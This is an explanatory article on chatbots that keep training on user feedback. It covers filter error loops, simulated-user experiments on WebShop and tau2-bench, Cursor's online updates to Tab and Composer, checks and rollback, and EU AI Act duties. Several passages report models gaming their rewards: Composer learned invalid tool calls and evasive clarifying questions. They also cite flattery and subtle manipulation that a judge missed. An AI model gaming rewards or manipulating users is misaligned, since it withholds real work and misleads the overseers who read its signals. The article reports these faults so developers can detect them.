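After an update, users react to the new model's answers, so a filter's errors in one cycle affect the data it receives in the next. Suppose a filter keeps the false correction from the user with the outdated phone, and the updated model tells more people that it is 6 p.m. in Almaty. Most have no reason to doubt it, so some write "thanks". The filter counts this as approval, and the next update makes the model even more likely to say "6 p.m."

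### How errors build up

Whether this loop improves a model or damages it depends largely on whether the filter accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of right answers that it accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones. If the updated model gives right answers as often as they occur in the accepted data, then in each cycle

new odds of a right answer = old odds × *a* / *b*.

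The table starts with a model that is right 80% of the time.

| The filter accepts | Right answers after 5 cycles | Right answers after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 92% | 97% |
| 40% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 57% | 30% |

Real models don't copy the accepted data this exactly, so the speed is only illustrative. But a small difference in what the filter accepts can have a large effect after ten cycles. A filter can also favour right answers overall but wrong ones on a single subject, such as a recent change that most users haven't heard about. Average accuracy then rises while accuracy on that subject falls.

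Bias can build up in the same way. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against one group of applicants. If its developer retrains it on its own output, the bias may grow. The applicants it turned away never get a chance to do the job well, so the new data contains little that could correct the bias.

When users who correct a chatbot stop using it, later training data loses their corrections even if no filter removes them. Suppose that 200 people who know the time in Almaty correct the model in the first cycle, and 40% of those remaining leave after each cycle. Another 100 people, who don't know the time, thank the model in every cycle. By the fourth cycle, corrections have fallen to 43 and approval has risen from 33% of reactions to 70%, although the answer is still wrong. A developer who looks only at reactions would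 think the model had improved, so the number of users who leave matters too.

### Nightly training with five kinds of filter

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small models through many updates, in 127 runs that mostly lasted from 14 days to a year. Each run used Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Those weights stayed fixed, and training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The cycle had four steps:

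1. During the day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt.
2. A filter chose which attempts to accept as training examples.
3. At night, the adapter trained on the accepted attempts, along with recent ones from earlier nights.
4. The model took a fixed test of tasks that it never trained on.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product that meets a request and buys it. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average match between request and purchase. The model with 0.6 billion weights started at about 13.

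| What chose the training examples | Information it used | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The kind of reaction, always interpreted correctly | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and the purchase | 27 |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| A separate reaction classifier | The request and the user's reaction | 23–45, depending on the version |
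| Nothing (no training) | – | 14 |

The model that judged its own work reached a score of 55 by day 7 and then lost half of that in a week. In a longer test, the model that also received the user's words peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5, while a run that used the true outcome ended at 61. Changing the adapter's design to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

Before training, the model bought something in 19% of the test tasks, and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The runs therefore mostly measure whether the model learned to finish a purchase. In the runs that Kongsilp describes as collapsed, the model had nearly stopped buying. Learning to match products better might require more examples, and a few bad examples might harm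 that learning less.

### Polite thanks for a failure

The reaction classifier was a second small model that never trained during a run, so the shopping model's updates could not change how it judged reactions. It classed each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and only approved attempts became training examples. (A disapproved attempt on WebShop led to one retry, which could become an example if the user approved of it.)

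The first version of the classifier did reasonably well with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so that some complained politely, gave vague replies or gave up with thanks. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. An improved version of the classifier gave this exchange the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, and the failed attempt became a training example.

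Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night, when each had trained on one to three such attempts, and their scores stayed at or near zero. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the score for training on true outcomes. Kongsilp changed the nightly training to give long attempts less weight and to wait for at least five accepted examples, but two of five runs still collapsed.

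A stricter version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, if so, whether the verdict was good. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

Four of the five runs with the stricter version scored 53–60 on day 14. Their scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, about the same as when the model judged itself. (The fifth run collapsed after training on a single example of the model politely giving up on the first night.) Yet only 2–10% of the examples in these four runs were failures. The runs accepted about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 when examples were selected by their true outcomes, so a shortage of examples may be the cause. But some earlier runs had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp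 suggests limiting a run with true outcomes to two examples a day, which would test whether the shortage explains the decline.

Better language understanding alone may not stop a model from mistaking polite dissatisfaction for approval. Qwen3-32B, the much larger model whose labels trained the stricter classifier, counted about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written those reactions itself.

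### What the correlation of −0.81 means

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the rank correlation between the share of failures among accepted examples and the final score was −0.81, so runs with a smaller share of failures tended to score higher. A value of −1 would mean that ordering the runs from smallest to largest share of failures also ordered them from highest to lowest score.

Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. A model that has stopped buying produces only failures, so any example the filter then accepts is a failure too. Runs that used the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, because they had no failures and all scored about 63. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61. Among runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures was only weakly related to the score.

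The first night gives better evidence, because the models had not yet diverged. Of 20 runs with a reaction classifier, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining one accepted no examples. A run accepted at most six examples on its first night, so one failure could be most of what it trained on. A developer with millions of examples faces less risk from each one, but may have just as few on a narrow topic such as Kazakh time zones.

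### Users who cannot see the outcome

In the last experiment, the models acted as customer service agents on the τ²-bench benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and left, although the model had not completed the task.

The stricter classifier correctly recognised that these customers were pleased, but about 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures (185 of 232 for the larger model and 170 of 212 for the smaller one). Before any training, it had already accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. By the formula above, filtering on those reactions made the airline data worse than the model's unfiltered output.

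After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 25% to 2% on airline tasks and from 23% to 4% across all the test tasks. A filter that prompts users to be clearer could not have prevented this, because the customers could not have known that the tasks had failed. For the same reason, ratings in the *RLHS* experiment worked better when they were collected after a simulated purchase.

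Training only on true successes also made the larger model worse at some tasks. It improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it had not practised, and from 11% to 6% on retail tasks. About three-quarters of its training examples were airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. A filter that keeps only successes can therefore leave out the tasks where a model most needs practice. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because each result comes from three runs on small tests and there was no untrained comparison on this benchmark.

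All the users were simulated, and these models are far smaller than commercial chatbots. A larger model may judge its own work better. The comparison with true outcomes isn't entirely fair, because the other filters allowed retries and trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. Kongsilp also designed the stricter classifier after seeing the polite give-ups, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the shopper's. The classifier's improvement on WebShop therefore comes partly from catching a failure Kongsilp already knew about.

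### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, the code-editor company, updates models used by real programmers. It began with Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

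0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

The training method needs user reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older one are responses to choices that the new model may no longer make. Cursor therefore released each new version of Tab to users and collected the data for the next training step within about two hours.

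In March 2026 Cursor reported a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in each cycle Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result on several benchmarks. If the scores don't drop significantly, Cursor releases the new version. The whole process takes about five hours.

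Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These results are better evidence than simulations because they come from programmers doing real work. But Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, error margins, or how many updates produced the gains. The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards, which makes the gains weaker evidence, as in the GPT-4o user trial.

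### How discarding examples taught a model to fail

Composer uses tools, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. This taught the model to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a model facing a hard task makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and an invalid call 10% of the time, and most proper attempts fail. Training penalises the failed attempts, which makes them less likely, but it doesn't penalise the invalid calls because the filter has removed them. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so invalid calls become more common. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

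In reinforcement learning, discarding an example is equivalent to giving it a neutral score, and training favours a neutral score over a penalty. Tab's reward deliberately used this effect to teach the model to show nothing when a suggestion was likely to be wrong. A developer should check which behaviour a filter removes, as well as whether the removed examples look useless.

Another part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, so a filter that judged each question separately could not have caught this. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less often, and changed the reward.

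Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, where cheating only produces a higher score. Programmers will complain if a tool stops doing its job, and each complaint helps Cursor fix the reward. This argument is strongest for faults that users can see. It is weaker for flattery and for the kind of manipulation that models learned in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which was so subtle that a judge model missed it.

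### Later reports

In May 2026 Cursor reported a more precise way of correcting tool calls in Composer 2.5. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist but completes the task after hundreds of other calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how it changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match the new probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. SDPO uses a user's follow-up in much the same way, but a follow-up isn't known to be correct, as the list of tools is.

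The amount of interaction data has also grown. By July 2026, Cursor had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with its agents. Those agents increasingly work for hours before a programmer returns. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the programmer judges a finished result.

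In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) extracted reusable knowledge from records of a model's games, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. The model's accuracy rose over successive rounds, and the extracted knowledge worked much better than the raw records. The tests used text-based games, so they don't show whether the extracted knowledge would include false beliefs that many users share.

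### Checks in every cycle

A developer can catch gradual damage by testing each release on a fixed reference set of questions with checked answers, kept out of training. The developer should compare each release with both the previous version and one from several months ago, because small losses can add up. If each release may score up to 0.2 points below the last, the model can lose 10 points over 50 releases without failing a test. At one release every five hours, that would take about ten days.

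Some answers in the set will go out of date, as the one about the time in Almaty did. The developer should correct them and retest the older versions, or the scores won't be comparable. It also helps to add new questions regularly and to keep some out of routine decisions. If a developer chooses among hundreds of versions by their scores on the same questions, the chosen model may be good at little besides those questions.

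The model that chooses the training examples should not learn from them. Kongsilp's reaction classifier was right about 83% of the time on a fixed set of reactions at both the start and the end of a 14-day run. But a model that is never updated keeps making the same mistakes. In a test on unfamiliar kinds of task, the classifier counted 8.1% of disapproving reactions about bookings and orders as approval, well above its 3% target. Developers therefore need to update the model that chooses examples occasionally, using separately checked data, and test the new version before it replaces the old one.

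An average can hide serious damage to one subject or group. If 1% of conversations concern Central Asia and their error rate rises from 5% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.15%. A separate test of 200 questions about the region would show about 40 errors instead of 10. Tests by language and dialect work the same way, and the developer can combine them with audits of what the filter rejected.

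Gradual release limits how many people a bad update reaches. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a new version causes serious harm in one in 10,000. If 1% of users receive that version, it will cause about ten harmful conversations a day, but only about two in the first five hours. Reviewers might not recognise two cases as a pattern. A company that updates its model every few hours must either accept the risk of missing the problem or hold back some releases for longer.

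Developers can also keep a small group of users on an older version for several weeks to see whether people on the new version leave more often, even if those who remain give better ratings. This comparison wouldn't detect flattery that users enjoy, so developers still need to test for accuracy.

### Why deleting an example is not enough

Training on an example changes a model's weights, and deleting the example from storage afterwards doesn't change them back. Suppose a model has a single weight, the hour it gives for Almaty, and each training example moves that weight halfway toward the user's answer.

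| Step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Start with the correct answer | 5 |
| Train on the false correction "6" | 5.5 |
| Train on a true "5" | 5.25 |
| Train on another true "5" | 5.125 |

Without the false correction, the weight would still be 5. Deleting the correction from storage now leaves the weight at 5.125. Subtracting the half-hour it originally added gives 4.625, which is further from 5, because the two later examples had already removed part of the error. Each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so in a chatbot with billions of weights, no simple subtraction will undo one example among millions.

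More training on true examples reduces the effect of a false one but may not remove it. The reliable method is to restore a version saved before the false example and repeat the later training without it. If the example entered in update 10 and the developer discovers it after update 30, the developer has to restore version 9 and repeat 21 updates. The interactions used in those updates also need checking, because some users were reacting to answers from affected models and may, for example, have thanked the model for answering "6 p.m." in the data for update 20.

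This is possible only if the developer has kept the right records. For each example, the developer should store a pseudonym for the account, the version of the model that wrote the answer, the filter's decision and the reason for it, and the updates that used the example. If the developer later discovers the hotel owner's two hundred accounts, it can use these records to find which versions trained on their ratings. Methods that trace a behaviour back to training examples can suggest where to look when the source is unknown, but they are less reliable than records.

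Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, is quicker than retraining but loses everything the model has learned since. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, the update was less than a week old and the previous version was the obvious one to restore. If a model declines slowly, there may be no obvious version to restore. The developer must also keep the bad examples out of the next cycle, or the restored model will learn from them again.

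### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these checks for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. A system that uses a general chatbot's model to rank job applicants could be high-risk, but the chatbot itself isn't high-risk merely because it trains on conversations.

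Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments in force since July 2026, providers must look for biases that could harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must do this especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

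Article 15 deals directly with systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops that remain. A company that retrains a hiring system on recruiters' choices would therefore have to consider whether the system's own rankings had influenced those choices. Where appropriate, developers' security measures must also prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article requires a particular filter or sets an acceptable error rate.

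These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

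The amended law also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as information about race or religion, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may process this data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they protect the people concerned. The European Union extended this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, so a chatbot company could check whether its filter removes more good data from one ethnic group than from others.

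The provision on systems already on the market doesn't specify whether repeated changes to a model's weights count as a significant change in design. For example, a hiring system released in 2027 could keep the same software and purpose while hundreds of updates change how it ranks applicants.
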